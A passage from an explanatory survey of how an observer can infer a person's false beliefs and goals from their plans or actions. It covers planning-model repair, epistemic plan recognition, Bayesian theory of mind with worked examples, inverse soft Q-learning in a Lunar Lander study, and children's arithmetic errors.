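In Ruth's case, the program could remove the precondition about the bridge or add an effect to loading the pump. It would miss the possibility that she thinks the bridge is open, because it changes only actions. An earlier method by Göbelbecker and colleagues, which Bercher and colleagues include in their survey, changes only the initial facts and would find that belief. Omar needs both kinds of change, and he could get them by treating the initial facts as effects of an imaginary first action. The program could then represent a false belief about a fact as a change to that action.

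A change to an action applies every time the plan uses that action. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a four-step plan uses one action twice and leaves three preconditions unmet. Removing the preconditions would repair the plan with three changes, but two changes to the effects of the repeated action are enough. Minimising the number of changes therefore favours a single misconception about an action the proposer uses often over several about actions she uses once. This seems reasonable, since someone who is wrong about an action will rely on the mistake whenever she uses that action.

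The search can be hard. Lin and Bercher (2021) showed in *Change the World* that most versions of the problem are NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed repair but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Bercher and colleagues report that without a plan to start from, finding changes that make some plan possible is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. In this respect, an observer who has heard the plan is better off than one who has heard only the goal. Lin and Bercher also covered models that describe how tasks break down into steps, which is where Calistri's structural misconceptions would lie. In *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?* (2023), they added plans that must not work to that setting and found that the difficulty ranges from NP to the next level above it.

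Lin, Grastien and Bercher tested the program on 38 standard planning models, planting an error in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the actions in each. Of 5,460 test cases with a single plan, the program repaired all but one within half a second. About 73 per cent of its repairs corrected a planted error, or 76 per cent when it had several plans. The researchers don't treat these figures as a measure of success, because a modeller who doesn't know where the errors are can only say which repair he prefers. The figures matter more to Omar than the speed, because about a quarter of the repairs did not identify a real difference between the two models. The planted errors were also random, unlike people's misconceptions, so the rate for real proposers could be quite different.

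*Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) gives the program a second kind of evidence: plans that the flawed model allows but that fail in reality. The user also has to say which step fails. In conversation, the similar evidence is a plan that the proposer rejects. If Ruth says that they can't send the pump by boat because the jetty is too weak, Omar learns about a restriction in her model that her own plan would not have revealed.

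Lin and colleagues tested this on 15 models with random errors, some of which made the rules too loose and others too strict. On average, adding the failing plans raised the share of errors that the program corrected from 26 to 44 per cent, but the share of its changes that corrected an error fell from 70 to 67 per cent. The researchers write that this second share improved in more than half of the models, but their results show an improvement in only five. They attribute the decreases to chance, because the program picks at random among equally small repairs.

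They also made three flawed models by hand. In two of them, the older program found nothing to repair, because every plan that worked in reality was also valid in the flawed model. With the failing plans, the new program corrected every error in all three. Ruth's detour through the hills is similar. She believes in a restriction that does not exist, so any plan she thinks will work is also valid in Omar's model.

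Bercher and colleagues say that little research has been done on how to choose among repairs. One option they mention is to compare the plans that each repaired model allows, but this can take a great deal of computation. Another is to use a large language model to estimate how likely each change is. It would presumably give a low rating to a change that makes loading a pump open a bridge, but it would still have to choose between Ruth's two more sensible mistakes.

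### Planning from the other person's beliefs

In epistemic plan recognition, an observer uses her existing view of an actor's beliefs to work out what the actor is doing. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the observer two sets of beliefs, one about the world and one about the actor's beliefs. Beliefs can be nested, so the observer can recognise that someone who hides a cake in a bag wants to keep the host from knowing about it. A planner then works out what the actor could do to reach a goal, given the actor's beliefs.

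Shvo and colleagues define Pollack's terms so that a computer can check them. A plan is ill-formed if it would achieve the goal according to the actor's beliefs but not the observer's, and incoherent if it would achieve the goal according to neither. Suppose the woman with the cake has the wrong address for the party. An observer who knows this can tell that her plan is ill-formed as soon as she heads the wrong way, and can redirect her. The same journey is incoherent to an observer who thinks she has the right address. Shvo and colleagues suggest that this observer question her or revise what he thinks she believes.

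To infer the goal, their program compares two plans for each possibility, the cheapest that fits the observed actions and the cheapest that doesn't. If Δ is the extra cost of the plan that fits, the probability of the observations O given the goal G is

P(O | G) ≈ e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where β is a positive constant. The formula treats the actor as softmax-rational in choosing between the two plans. A goal becomes more probable if pursuing it would have cost her little extra to act as she did.

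In one test, a woman in a simulated disaster area sets off across a grid to find a colleague, who has moved without her knowledge. Shvo and colleagues ran 20 versions of this test with two kinds of observer. An observer who knew where she thought the colleague was ranked her true destination highest in 90 per cent of cases after a tenth of her actions, and in all cases after three tenths. An observer who assumed that she knew about the move did so in only 10 and 15 per cent of cases at the same points.

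They also compared three planners on puzzles in which agents spread or withhold information. With seven possible goals and a tenth of the actions observed, the true goal was among the most probable in at least 85 per cent of cases. With 40 per cent or more observed, it always was, provided the planner finished. Runs took from a fraction of a second to about 16 minutes, though one planner failed to finish the largest problems within half an hour. A faster search that produced worse plans found the true goal in only about a third of cases after a tenth of the actions, because the plan costs it compared were wrong. The simulated actors always followed optimal plans, unlike real people.

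In the disaster test, Shvo and colleagues told the successful observer about the woman's false belief rather than having him infer it from her path. The test is good evidence that an observer needs to know about such a belief, but to discover it from her path, he would have to try different beliefs as well as different goals.

### Which beliefs and intentions the actions require

Farrell and Ware (2020) try both in *Narrative Planning for Belief and Intention Recognition*. They use a narrative planner, a program that generates stories in which characters act for reasons but may have false beliefs. An action is explained if it begins a series of steps, none of them unnecessary, that the character believes will achieve something he intends. The later steps need not happen. For example, a man's walk to a locked shop is explained if he wanted bread and thought he could buy it there.

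The method starts with a list of candidates, each a combination of beliefs and intentions. For every candidate, the program generates possible sequences of events that contain the observed actions in order. It keeps the sequences that explain the most observed actions and, among those, the ones with the fewest unexplained actions overall. A candidate stays on the list if at least one of its sequences is kept. Farrell and Ware do not favour shorter plans because they don't assume that people plan efficiently.

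They first tested the method on simulated agents who move around four rooms, trade items and sometimes lie about what they want. The program had ten candidates for each of 855 action sequences, some of them incomplete. It identified the correct candidate in 242 cases, or 28 per cent, and could not eliminate any in 22. Even when the sequence was complete, about two candidates remained on average. The runs took about three weeks of computer time, although no story had more than five steps.

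In a second test, Farrell and Ware used recordings of people playing a police training simulation. The player is an officer who can get a man with a knife to surrender by keeping a distance and taking cover behind the car. Players may not know that the car gives safe cover, that going closer makes the man want to attack, or that pointing a gun at him does too. A player may be unaware of any combination of these three facts, which gives eight possible sets of beliefs. Combined with six sets of intentions, these make 48 candidates, and each further belief a player might lack would double that number.

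Three raters watched videos of 33 sessions and judged what each player believed and wanted. In 12 sessions, at least two of them agreed on every point, and the program's surviving candidates included their answer in eight of those 12. The program kept eight candidates on average, and a random choice of eight would have included the raters' answer about 17 per cent of the time. Under a looser comparison that allowed for disagreement among the raters, the program matched them in 20 of the 33 sessions. Nobody knew what the players had believed, so these figures measure agreement with the raters, not accuracy.

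In one session the player walked up to the man, drew a gun, moved around and eventually shot him. In all four surviving candidates, the player wanted the man to surrender but didn't know that distance and cover would help, and the raters agreed. An observer who assumed that the player understood the situation would have found it hard to infer anything but an intention to kill.

The program made the same mistake with other players, who ordered the man to surrender several times, perhaps because the simulation didn't clearly show that he had heard. In the program's model, the first order always made him want to surrender if he was within earshot, so repeating it had no purpose. Candidate explanations in which the player wanted to kill him could often account for more of the actions, even when the raters thought the player wanted a peaceful ending. None of the candidates allowed for the player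 believing that the man hadn't heard, so the program had no harmless explanation for the repeated orders.

Farrell and Ware deliberately leave ties unbroken because they think the best choice depends on how the observer will use the answer. One could prefer the candidate with the fewest false beliefs. A tutoring program might do better to assume the most, so that it doesn't skip something the student needs to learn, and a police trainer might assume that the player meant well if any surviving candidate allows it. Omar could settle his tie as the tutoring program would, by telling Ruth both that the county restricts trucks on the bridge and that the restriction is still in force. He would need to know something about Ruth to judge which of the two she is more likely to have missed.

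## Weighing possible beliefs by probability

Omar could not choose between Ruth's two sensible mistakes by counting changes to his model. He might be able to if he knew that the county closed the bridge only yesterday and that Ruth has been sending out trucks for ten years. She could easily have missed the notice, but she must know that some bridges are off limits to trucks. Counting leaves out this sort of knowledge and amounts to assuming that every possible change is equally likely to be one of Ruth's false beliefs, and that no false belief makes another more likely. If each change has the same probability p, a set of k changes has a probability proportional to (p / (1 − p))^k, so when p is small, the smallest set that explains the plan is also the most probable. An observer who knows something about the proposer can do better by giving each explanation its own probability.

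### Prior and likelihood

Suppose an observer has a list of hypotheses, each of which combines a set of beliefs b with a goal g, and then hears a plan π. The probability that a proposer has these beliefs and this goal and also proposes π is P(b, g) × P(π | b, g). It is also P(π) × P(b, g | π), since the order in which one considers the two doesn't matter. Setting these equal and dividing by P(π) gives Bayes' rule:

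P(b, g | π) = P(π | b, g) × P(b, g) / P(π).

P(b, g) is the prior, or how probable the hypothesis was before the observer heard the plan. P(π | b, g) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with those beliefs and that goal would propose this plan. The result on the left is the posterior. P(π) is the overall probability of hearing the plan, which the observer finds by multiplying prior and likelihood for each hypothesis and adding up the products. It is the same for every hypothesis, so researchers usually leave it out and write

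P(b, g | π) ∝ P(π | b, g) × P(b, g).

Each hypothesis has to pair a belief with a goal, because different combinations of the two can explain the same action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and want only the night drop box. An observer who decided on Harold's goal before considering his beliefs could easily get the goal wrong.

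To calculate the likelihood, the observer needs a model of how people choose plans. The usual choice is a softmax-rational one:

P(π | b, g) = exp(β · V(π)) / Σ exp(β · V(π′)),

where V(π) is the value that someone who believed b and wanted g would expect from the plan, and the sum runs over all the plans π′ that this person could have proposed. β does the same work as α in the version by Evans and colleagues. Because of the sum, a plan's likelihood depends on the alternatives. If Ruth thinks that the old bridge is open but also knows about the shorter route over the new one, her plan is valid in her world model and still improbable. Omar can therefore count the existence of a better route as evidence about her beliefs without having to insist that she always finds the best plan.

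The formula comes from physics, where the temperature is 1/β, so choices become more random as the temperature rises. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) instead calls β itself the temperature, but a larger β still means better choices.

### Alice's prescription in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Before Bob sees the prescription, he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Alice knows about Charlie's allergy and wants to heal him. He puts the chance that she doesn't know about the allergy at 8 per cent, and the chance that it has lapsed and she knows this but he doesn't at about 2 per cent. He also allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that she knows about the allergy and wants to harm Charlie. He then estimates how likely she would be to prescribe penicillin in each case.

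| Bob's hypothesis about Alice | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows of an active allergy, wants to heal | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 1.8% |
| Unaware of the allergy, wants to heal | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 78.5% |
| Knows that the allergy has lapsed, wants to heal | 0.0199 | 0.5 | 0.00995 | 19.5% |
| Knows of an active allergy, wants to harm | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 0.2% |

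The products add up to 0.05094, and dividing each by this total gives the posteriors. The first row covers slips, since an Alice who knows about the allergy and means well would prescribe penicillin only by accident.

Bob should now think that Alice probably doesn't know about the allergy. He should also be much less sure of his own information, because the chance that he is wrong has risen from 2 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. Harm has the highest likelihood in the table but remains the least probable explanation. It would be as probable as ignorance only if Bob thought that about one doctor in 22 in Alice's position wanted to hurt the patient.

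The prescription doesn't help Bob choose between the second and third rows, because both make penicillin equally likely. He thought ignorance about four times as probable as a lapsed allergy before he saw it, and he still does. His preference comes entirely from the priors, which are guesses. Suppose that Charlie's chart has a large red allergy warning on the front. Bob might then put the chance that Alice is unaware at 0.008 instead of 0.08, and raise the first prior to 0.972 to make up the difference. With the same prescription and likelihoods, ignorance falls to 27 per cent, a slip rises to about 6 per cent, and a lapsed allergy becomes the most probable explanation at 66 per cent, which would mean that Bob himself is wrong.

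The answer also depends on β. Say Alice is choosing between penicillin and one other antibiotic that would treat the infection equally well. If she thinks Charlie can take either, they have the same value to her, and the softmax formula gives each a probability of 0.5 whatever β is. If she knows about the active allergy and wants to heal Charlie, penicillin is worth much less to her, and a likelihood of 0.001 means that β times the difference in value is about 6.9. Halving β raises this likelihood to 0.031, which gives a slip a posterior of 36 per cent and ignorance only 52 per cent. Doubling β lowers the likelihood to about one in a million. Malice is then over a hundred times as probable as a slip, whereas with the original β a slip was ten times as probable as malice. If β is zero, every likelihood is 0.5 and Bob learns nothing from the prescription.

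One way to set β is to fit it to the behaviour of people whose goals are already known. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), which describes a system that shares control with a person, fits a β of 10 to 1,968 labelled cursor movements. Bob can't use that figure because β depends on the units used to measure value. He would need records of prescriptions and of what each doctor knew at the time, which are much harder to get than cursor movements.

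### Inferring goals in a maze

Baker and colleagues (2009) tested how closely this kind of calculation matches human judgement in the simpler case where the agent knows all the facts and the observer infers only the goal. Sixteen people watched animations of an "alien" moving through a maze towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

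The model's planner treats the maze as a Markov decision process, a formal description of the possible states, the actions available in each, and the results and penalties of those actions. Every step carries a penalty until the alien reaches its goal, so the planner tends to choose short paths. The model then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a probability for each goal. If the wall has a gap and the alien walks round it anyway, B becomes less probable, because the shortest way to B is through the gap. Walking round a solid wall does not make B less probable, and the participants made the same distinction.

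Baker and colleagues compared three models, each with a different prior over the alien's goals, and a simple heuristic that uses only the alien's latest move. In the first model the alien has one fixed goal, in the second the goal can change along the way, and in the third the alien may have a subgoal to visit first. The changing-goal model matched people's ratings best, with a correlation of 0.97, followed by the heuristic at 0.96, the subgoal model at 0.93 and the fixed-goal model at 0.82. In a second experiment, 16 other people saw a longer path and then judged the alien's goal at an earlier point. The changing-goal model again did best, at 0.95, against 0.91 for the heuristic and less than 0.6 for the other two. In a third experiment, 23 people saw several paths by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting point. The subgoal model matched their predictions best by far,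 with a correlation of 0.96.

An observer who allows enough subgoals can explain any path. Baker and colleagues point out that using Bayes' rule helps avoid this, because a more elaborate goal has a lower prior probability and must explain the path well enough to make up for it. Likewise, Omar can always explain Ruth's plan by attributing more false beliefs to her, but each additional one normally lowers the hypothesis's prior probability.

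A model that cannot represent the real reason for an action has to explain it in some other way. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with a β of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model with changing goals. The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of goal, so it had to treat detours as noise and assume that the alien was a worse planner. The model with changing goals may have had a similar limitation. When the alien walked round a wall with a gap in it and then turned towards B, that model inferred that the goal had changed. An alien that had not noticed the gap would have taken the same path, but all the models assumed that it could see the whole maze.

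### The student and the food trucks

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues removed that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

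People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the scene. He would have stopped at the first truck if he had wanted Korean food most, and stayed at the second if he had wanted Lebanese food most. Only a preference for Mexican food, combined with a belief that he had a fair chance of finding it, explains the whole walk.

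The model's planner uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a Markov decision process for an agent that cannot see everything. The agent's beliefs are a set of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world. The student might start with 0.6 for the Mexican truck in the far spot, 0.3 for the Lebanese truck and 0.1 for no truck. He updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule each time he sees something. When he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, its probability rises to 1, or very nearly 1 if he might have misread the sign. Each truck gives him a certain amount of enjoyment, and every step subtracts a small amount. The planner compares the effort of the walk with the chance of a better lunch, and if the chance is good enough, the plan is to walk round the building and look.

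For a single step, the observer's calculation is

P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S).

The rightmost factor is the observer's prior over the student's initial beliefs B₀, his desires D and the situation S. Moving left, P(O | S) is the probability that the student sees O in that situation, which depends on his line of sight. P(B₁ | O, B₀) is the probability that seeing O changes his beliefs from B₀ to B₁. P(A | B₁, D) is the softmax likelihood of his next action A, given his new beliefs and his desires. The full model repeats this for every step of the walk. When an observer hears a plan in advance, the proposer has not yet seen anything new, so the observer can leave out the two middle factors and use the shorter formula.

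Baker and colleagues made 78 scenes of this kind, varying the buildings, the trucks present, the starting point and the path. Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and, looking back, what he had believed about the far spot when he set out. The researchers compared the average ratings in 73 of the scenes with the model's output and with that of three simpler alternatives:

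- TrueBelief assumes that the student knows where every truck is.
- NoCost lets him have false beliefs but assumes that walking costs him nothing.
- MotionHeuristic has no planner and no beliefs. It converts the direction of his movement directly into ratings, using ten weights fitted to the participants' answers.

The correlations below are for scenes that the researchers held back when they fitted the models.

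| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

TrueBelief was bound to do badly on beliefs, because it cannot represent a false one. Its result for desires is more informative. If the student knew all along that the Lebanese truck was behind the building, his walk there and back was pointless, so TrueBelief must attribute it to chance instead of a preference for Mexican food. This is good experimental support for Critch and Krueger's claim that an observer who ignores false beliefs will misread preferences, at least if people's judgements are the standard. NoCost fails for a different reason. It assumes that the student doesn't mind walking, so a long detour doesn't show that he expected something worthwhile at the end of it.

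A heuristic with no concept of belief predicted what people would say about the student's beliefs as well as the full model did. The model's result for beliefs is therefore less impressive than it looks, because predicting those answers in these scenes did not require a planner. Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic's estimates of beliefs fall into two clusters with little variation inside them, and that it did worst of all on desires. Their stronger argument comes from a second experiment, described below.

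Participants also found beliefs harder to judge, and their ratings of them varied more with small differences in the layout. Baker and colleagues suggested why in a 2011 paper that presented an earlier version of the model. Someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it. This is perhaps less of a problem when a plan is stated in words, because the proposer may mention a belief along with the steps.

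In the second experiment, 176 people watched an agent's movements and had to infer which of three food carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, stood in each of three places they could not see into. They knew that the agent liked Afghani food best and Colombian least, that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed, and that he would keep looking until he found the best one open. In one scene he looks into the north spot, walks far enough to see the west spot, and then returns to the north. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. If he had still hoped to find the Afghani cart in the east, he would have gone on to look there, so he must have found it closed in the west. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with people's answers, compared with 0.63 for TrueBelief, 0.61 for the motion heuristic, even with 48 fitted weights,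 and 0.46 for NoCost.

Bob makes the same kind of inference when he takes Alice's prescription as evidence that the allergy has lapsed. The participants were told that the agent could see what they could not, but Bob has to judge how likely Alice is to know more than he does.

These correlations measure agreement with people's judgements, which can be wrong. The student is a coloured shape whose path the experimenters laid out, so he has no real beliefs to check the answers against. The researchers also fitted β to the participants' judgements, so it estimates how rational people expect others to be. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan well when they walk somewhere to get food, and that observers may then expect the same in matters where people plan badly. An AI system that copied human judgement would copy that mistake too. Researchers have since widened the range of beliefs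 that such models cover, and *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses a single model structure to infer people's desires and their beliefs about their physical and social surroundings.

### A planner for every hypothesis

Bob could guess his likelihoods, but a program has to calculate them by solving a planning problem for each combination of beliefs and goals a person might have, to predict what that person would do. In the 2011 version of the food-truck model, the student's liking for each truck could take seven values. With three trucks, this gives 7³ = 343 sets of desires, and the program had to solve a separate POMDP for each before it could evaluate a single step. A fourth truck would have raised the number to 2,401. Solving a POMDP exactly is intractable in general, so Baker and colleagues used approximate methods, which worked well in scenes this small.

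Pöppel and Kopp (2018), in *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*, measured how much computing time it takes to include beliefs in a model. They recorded 122 people steering a figure through mazes, in 687 completed trials. Each player did three kinds of trial. In one, the player could see everything. In another, four exits looked alike until the player had a clear line of sight to them, and only one was the right colour. In the third, the player knew where the exit was but could see only three squares of the maze in any direction. A full model, which considered what each player might believe about the exits and the maze, took about 550 times as long to process a move as a simple model that assumed the player knew everything. The simple model predicted moves much better than the full model when players did know everything, and much worse when they had to look for their exit.

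Their solution was to start with the simplest model and track its surprise, defined as −log P(a) for each action a and summed over the path. When the total passed a threshold, the program compared three simple models, each with a different fixed assumption about what the player knew, and switched to the one with the least surprise. This method took about 26 times as long as the simplest model and predicted the players' moves better on average than the full model. However, a model could predict well even when its assumption was wrong. Some players who had no idea where their exit was happened to walk straight to it, and the program selected a model that assumed they knew the way. It would make the same kind of error with someone who proposes a good plan because of two mistakes that cancel out.

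A language model can provide likelihoods with less computation. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot has to work out what a person is trying to build. A language model generates plausible actions for each possible goal, and the robot compares them with what the person has done, so it doesn't need to compute an optimal plan for every goal. The likelihoods are then only as good as the language model's predictions of what people would do.

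Faster planning would not help if the true explanation were missing from the list. Leaving out a hypothesis gives it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Bob's table omits one of the five explanations of Alice's prescription, that she knows about the allergy but thinks a low dose is safe. If she believes this, he will still conclude that she is probably unaware of the allergy, and he will have no reason to suspect a gap in his list because ignorance explains the prescription so well. If he had also left out ignorance and the lapsed allergy, only a slip and malice would remain, and the probability of malice would rise from 0.2 to 9 per cent without any new evidence against Alice.

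An observer also can't list every possible belief. Pöppel and Kopp's mazes had 260 squares, each of which could be open or blocked, so a player who saw only part of a maze could in principle have believed in any of 2^260 layouts, or about 10^78. They considered only two possibilities, that the player knew the maze or that he assumed every square he hadn't seen was open. The second is a sensible guess about someone in an unfamiliar maze, but neither covers a player who wrongly expects a wall. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods of this kind typically consider only a finite set of goals, or simple ones. Their lists of possible beliefs tend to be just as limited. Some researchers now use language models to propose the hypotheses.

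The food-truck study shows how a short list of possible beliefs can leave out one that would explain a person's actions. Baker and colleagues excluded five of their 78 scenes from the 2017 analysis because the model could not explain them. In these scenes, the student takes the longer way round the building, although no preference among the trucks and no belief about where they are parked would make that route better. The 2011 analysis had included such scenes, and they accounted for most of its largest errors. A student who thought the shorter path was blocked would have had a good reason to take the longer one, but the only false beliefs the model included were about the trucks.

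## Learning a person's mistaken model of how actions work

An observer can list the ways the student in the food-truck study could be wrong about which truck was parked where, but it is often impossible to list the ways a person could be wrong about how actions work. A driver on an icy road, for example, may overestimate the brakes' grip by any amount. Omar's search for the smallest change to his model can't find this mistake, because it only adds or removes facts, preconditions and effects, and the driver may have all of those right but still misjudge how well the brakes grip.

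Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use a person's actions to estimate his internal dynamics model, meaning his beliefs about how actions change the world. They assume that he acts almost optimally according to that model, and they try to find the world in which his actions would have been sensible. For example, people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia, so someone steering a boat for the first time may turn too late and hit the jetty, although the same steering would have worked well in a world without inertia.

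### Fitting beliefs to actions

A program normally learns how a system behaves from records of the state someone was in, the action he took and the state that followed. The state that followed does not reveal a person's mistaken model, because he chose his action for the result he expected, and the record contains only the result he got. Reddy and colleagues' algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, therefore infers the expected results from the states he was in and the actions he took. It starts with practice tasks whose goals the observer already knows. In principle it could work without known goals, but they found that the beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

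The algorithm treats the person as softmax-rational:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that he takes action a in state s and Q(s, a) is the value he expects from doing so. There is no β in this version, so the size of the rewards determines how reliably he picks the best action. The values have to satisfy the soft Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

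R is the immediate reward when action a leads to the next state s′, V(s′) is what he can expect to gain from there, and γ discounts later rewards. E is an average over the next states he thinks might follow, weighted by their probabilities T(s′ | s, a) under his internal dynamics model T. He therefore values an action by what he expects it to lead to, and his false beliefs affect his choices only through T.

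Suppose someone moves around a grid with four buttons and wants to reach a square above him. Suppose also that, under the real dynamics, Q is 4 for the "up" button and 1 for each of the others, so he presses "left" with a probability of about 4 per cent. If he has the "left" and "up" buttons mixed up, their values swap and the probability rises to 87 per cent. Pressing "left" is therefore 20 times as probable if he has mixed up the buttons as it is if he hasn't, and three such presses are about 8,000 times as probable.

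To find T, the algorithm minimises

c = Σ −log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)².

The first sum covers everything the person did on the practice tasks, and improbable actions make it larger. In the example, pressing "left" adds 3.1 under the real dynamics but only 0.14 if he has mixed up the buttons. The algorithm could easily reduce this sum by giving a high value to whatever he did, even if no belief about the buttons would justify it. The second sum prevents this by penalizing differences between Q and the value that T implies through the soft Bellman equation. δ is this difference for each state and action, and the constant ρ sets how heavily these differences are penalized. Because the algorithm adjusts the values and the beliefs together, it doesn't need to solve a separate planning problem for every possible set of beliefs, unlike the food-truck model.

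### Why one task is not enough

Several internal dynamics models can explain the same actions equally well. Reddy and colleagues point out that, with only one practice task, the algorithm may infer that the person thinks every action takes him straight to the target, in which case nothing he does counts as a mistake. By the softmax formula, however, a person with this belief would press all four buttons equally often. The algorithm could fit his actions better by inferring that he thinks only the buttons he pressed lead to the target. Omar had the same problem with the idea that loading a pump opens a bridge, which explained Ruth's plan only because it supplied exactly what the plan needed.

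One remedy is to watch the person do several tasks. Each task has its own values Q, but all the tasks share the same T, because what someone thinks a button does shouldn't depend on where he wants to go. Suppose he presses "left" whenever the target is above him, whether one square away or five. A belief that "left" moves him up one square would explain his choice on all of these tasks, while a belief that it jumps to one particular target would explain his choice on only one.

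The other remedy is a prior that ties his beliefs to the real dynamics:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a_int) f(a_int | s, a).

Here a_int is the action he would have taken if he had known the real dynamics, and f is the probability that he means a_int when he does a. The sum runs over all the actions he could have meant. Under this formula, he can be wrong about which button does what, but he can't expect a result that no button could produce from where he is.

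### Tests on simulated people

In their simulations, Reddy and colleagues chose the false beliefs themselves, so they could check whether the algorithm found them. The simplest test used a seven-by-seven grid, with one task for each of the 49 possible target squares. The algorithm was given 1,000 attempts at each practice task. One simulated user had the four buttons mixed up the same way everywhere, while another had them mixed up differently in different parts of the grid, so that "left" might move him down in the top half and right in the bottom half.

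The algorithm's estimates became more accurate with more practice tasks. It learned the consistent mix-up much more easily, and the prior helped there. When the mix-up varied from place to place, the prior helped only sometimes. The difference in difficulty makes sense, since a consistent mix-up shows its effects in every square, whereas one that varies has to be learned piece by piece.

The next simulated user steered a moving object with arrow keys and misunderstood inertia. The keys controlled acceleration, but he thought they controlled velocity and that the object would stop when he let go. As a result, the object swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. From 49 tasks with 1,000 attempts each, the algorithm identified both mistakes and found that his other beliefs about the controls were right.

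Reddy and colleagues then tested what an observer would conclude about the user's goals. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method, which wrongly assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, failed to learn what the user wanted. It succeeded when given the internal dynamics model that their algorithm had learned. They also tried estimating beliefs and rewards together, without starting from known tasks. This did much worse than their method, though better than chance. These results support Critch and Krueger's warning about preference learning, at least for simulated people whose only fault is a false belief.

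### The Lunar Lander study

Real people may make mistakes for other reasons, so Reddy and colleagues also recruited 12 participants to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible flag positions served as the practice tasks. After a short practice, each participant played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between participants.

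Seven parameters, including engine power and game speed, govern the physics of the game. Reddy and colleagues could run the game with different settings but could not easily write its physics as an equation. They therefore drew 100 random combinations of the seven parameters and used the algorithm to estimate how likely each was to describe what players believed. Game speed mattered far more than the other six, so the researchers searched over different speeds with the rest at their normal values. The speed that best explained the players' actions was slower than the real one. Forces are weaker in a slower game, which fits the researchers' impression that people played as though they underestimated gravity and often crashed into the ground as a result.

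The program used this estimate to change what the controls did. Whenever a player pressed a button, it computed where the player expected the spacecraft to go next and carried out the action that would bring the spacecraft closest to that point. This did not require information about where the player was trying to land. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

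This is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence that the players held the belief. Reddy and colleagues had no independent record of what the players believed, and took the improvement as a reason to trust the estimate. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would probably help most players whatever they believed about gravity. Players performed 18 actions a minute without help and 84 with it. Someone who understood the physics but couldn't react in time might also play as though the game were slower than it was. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding. In the terms used for Alice's prescription, this would be closer to a planning slip than to a false belief.

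The study also reveals little about differences between people. Reddy and colleagues trained each participant's assistance on the unassisted rounds of earlier participants, then confirmed that the participant's own rounds led to the same internal dynamics model. They found a mistake, or a limitation, that all the players seemed to share, but an observer such as Omar needs to know what Ruth in particular has got wrong.

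The method also becomes less reliable as the number of possible mistakes grows. Reddy and colleagues say that their models of continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and that larger models would need a better way to rule out unsuitable explanations. A relief depot could easily have more than seven rules about trucks.

Researchers had already fitted internal dynamics models to people's control of machines. In 2013, Golub, Chase and Yu published a method for brain–machine interfaces, which let someone control a device with brain activity. According to Reddy and colleagues, the method required linear dynamics and a particular form of reward, and assumed that sensory feedback is delayed. In a follow-up with monkeys, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (2015), Golub, Yu and Chase found that roughly 65 per cent of movement errors were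 explained by a mismatch between the animal's internal model and the real interface, rather than by random noise.

### Bugs in children's arithmetic

Teachers face the same problem when a child keeps making mistakes in arithmetic. Each written step is an action, and the child may have the wrong idea of what the steps should be. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher had thought for much of the school year that his answers were random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. For 2975 + 1828, he answered 3191 instead of 4803. This sum came from a word problem, and he had worked it out on scratch paper, so his teacher saw only the wrong answer and decided that he had trouble with word problems too.

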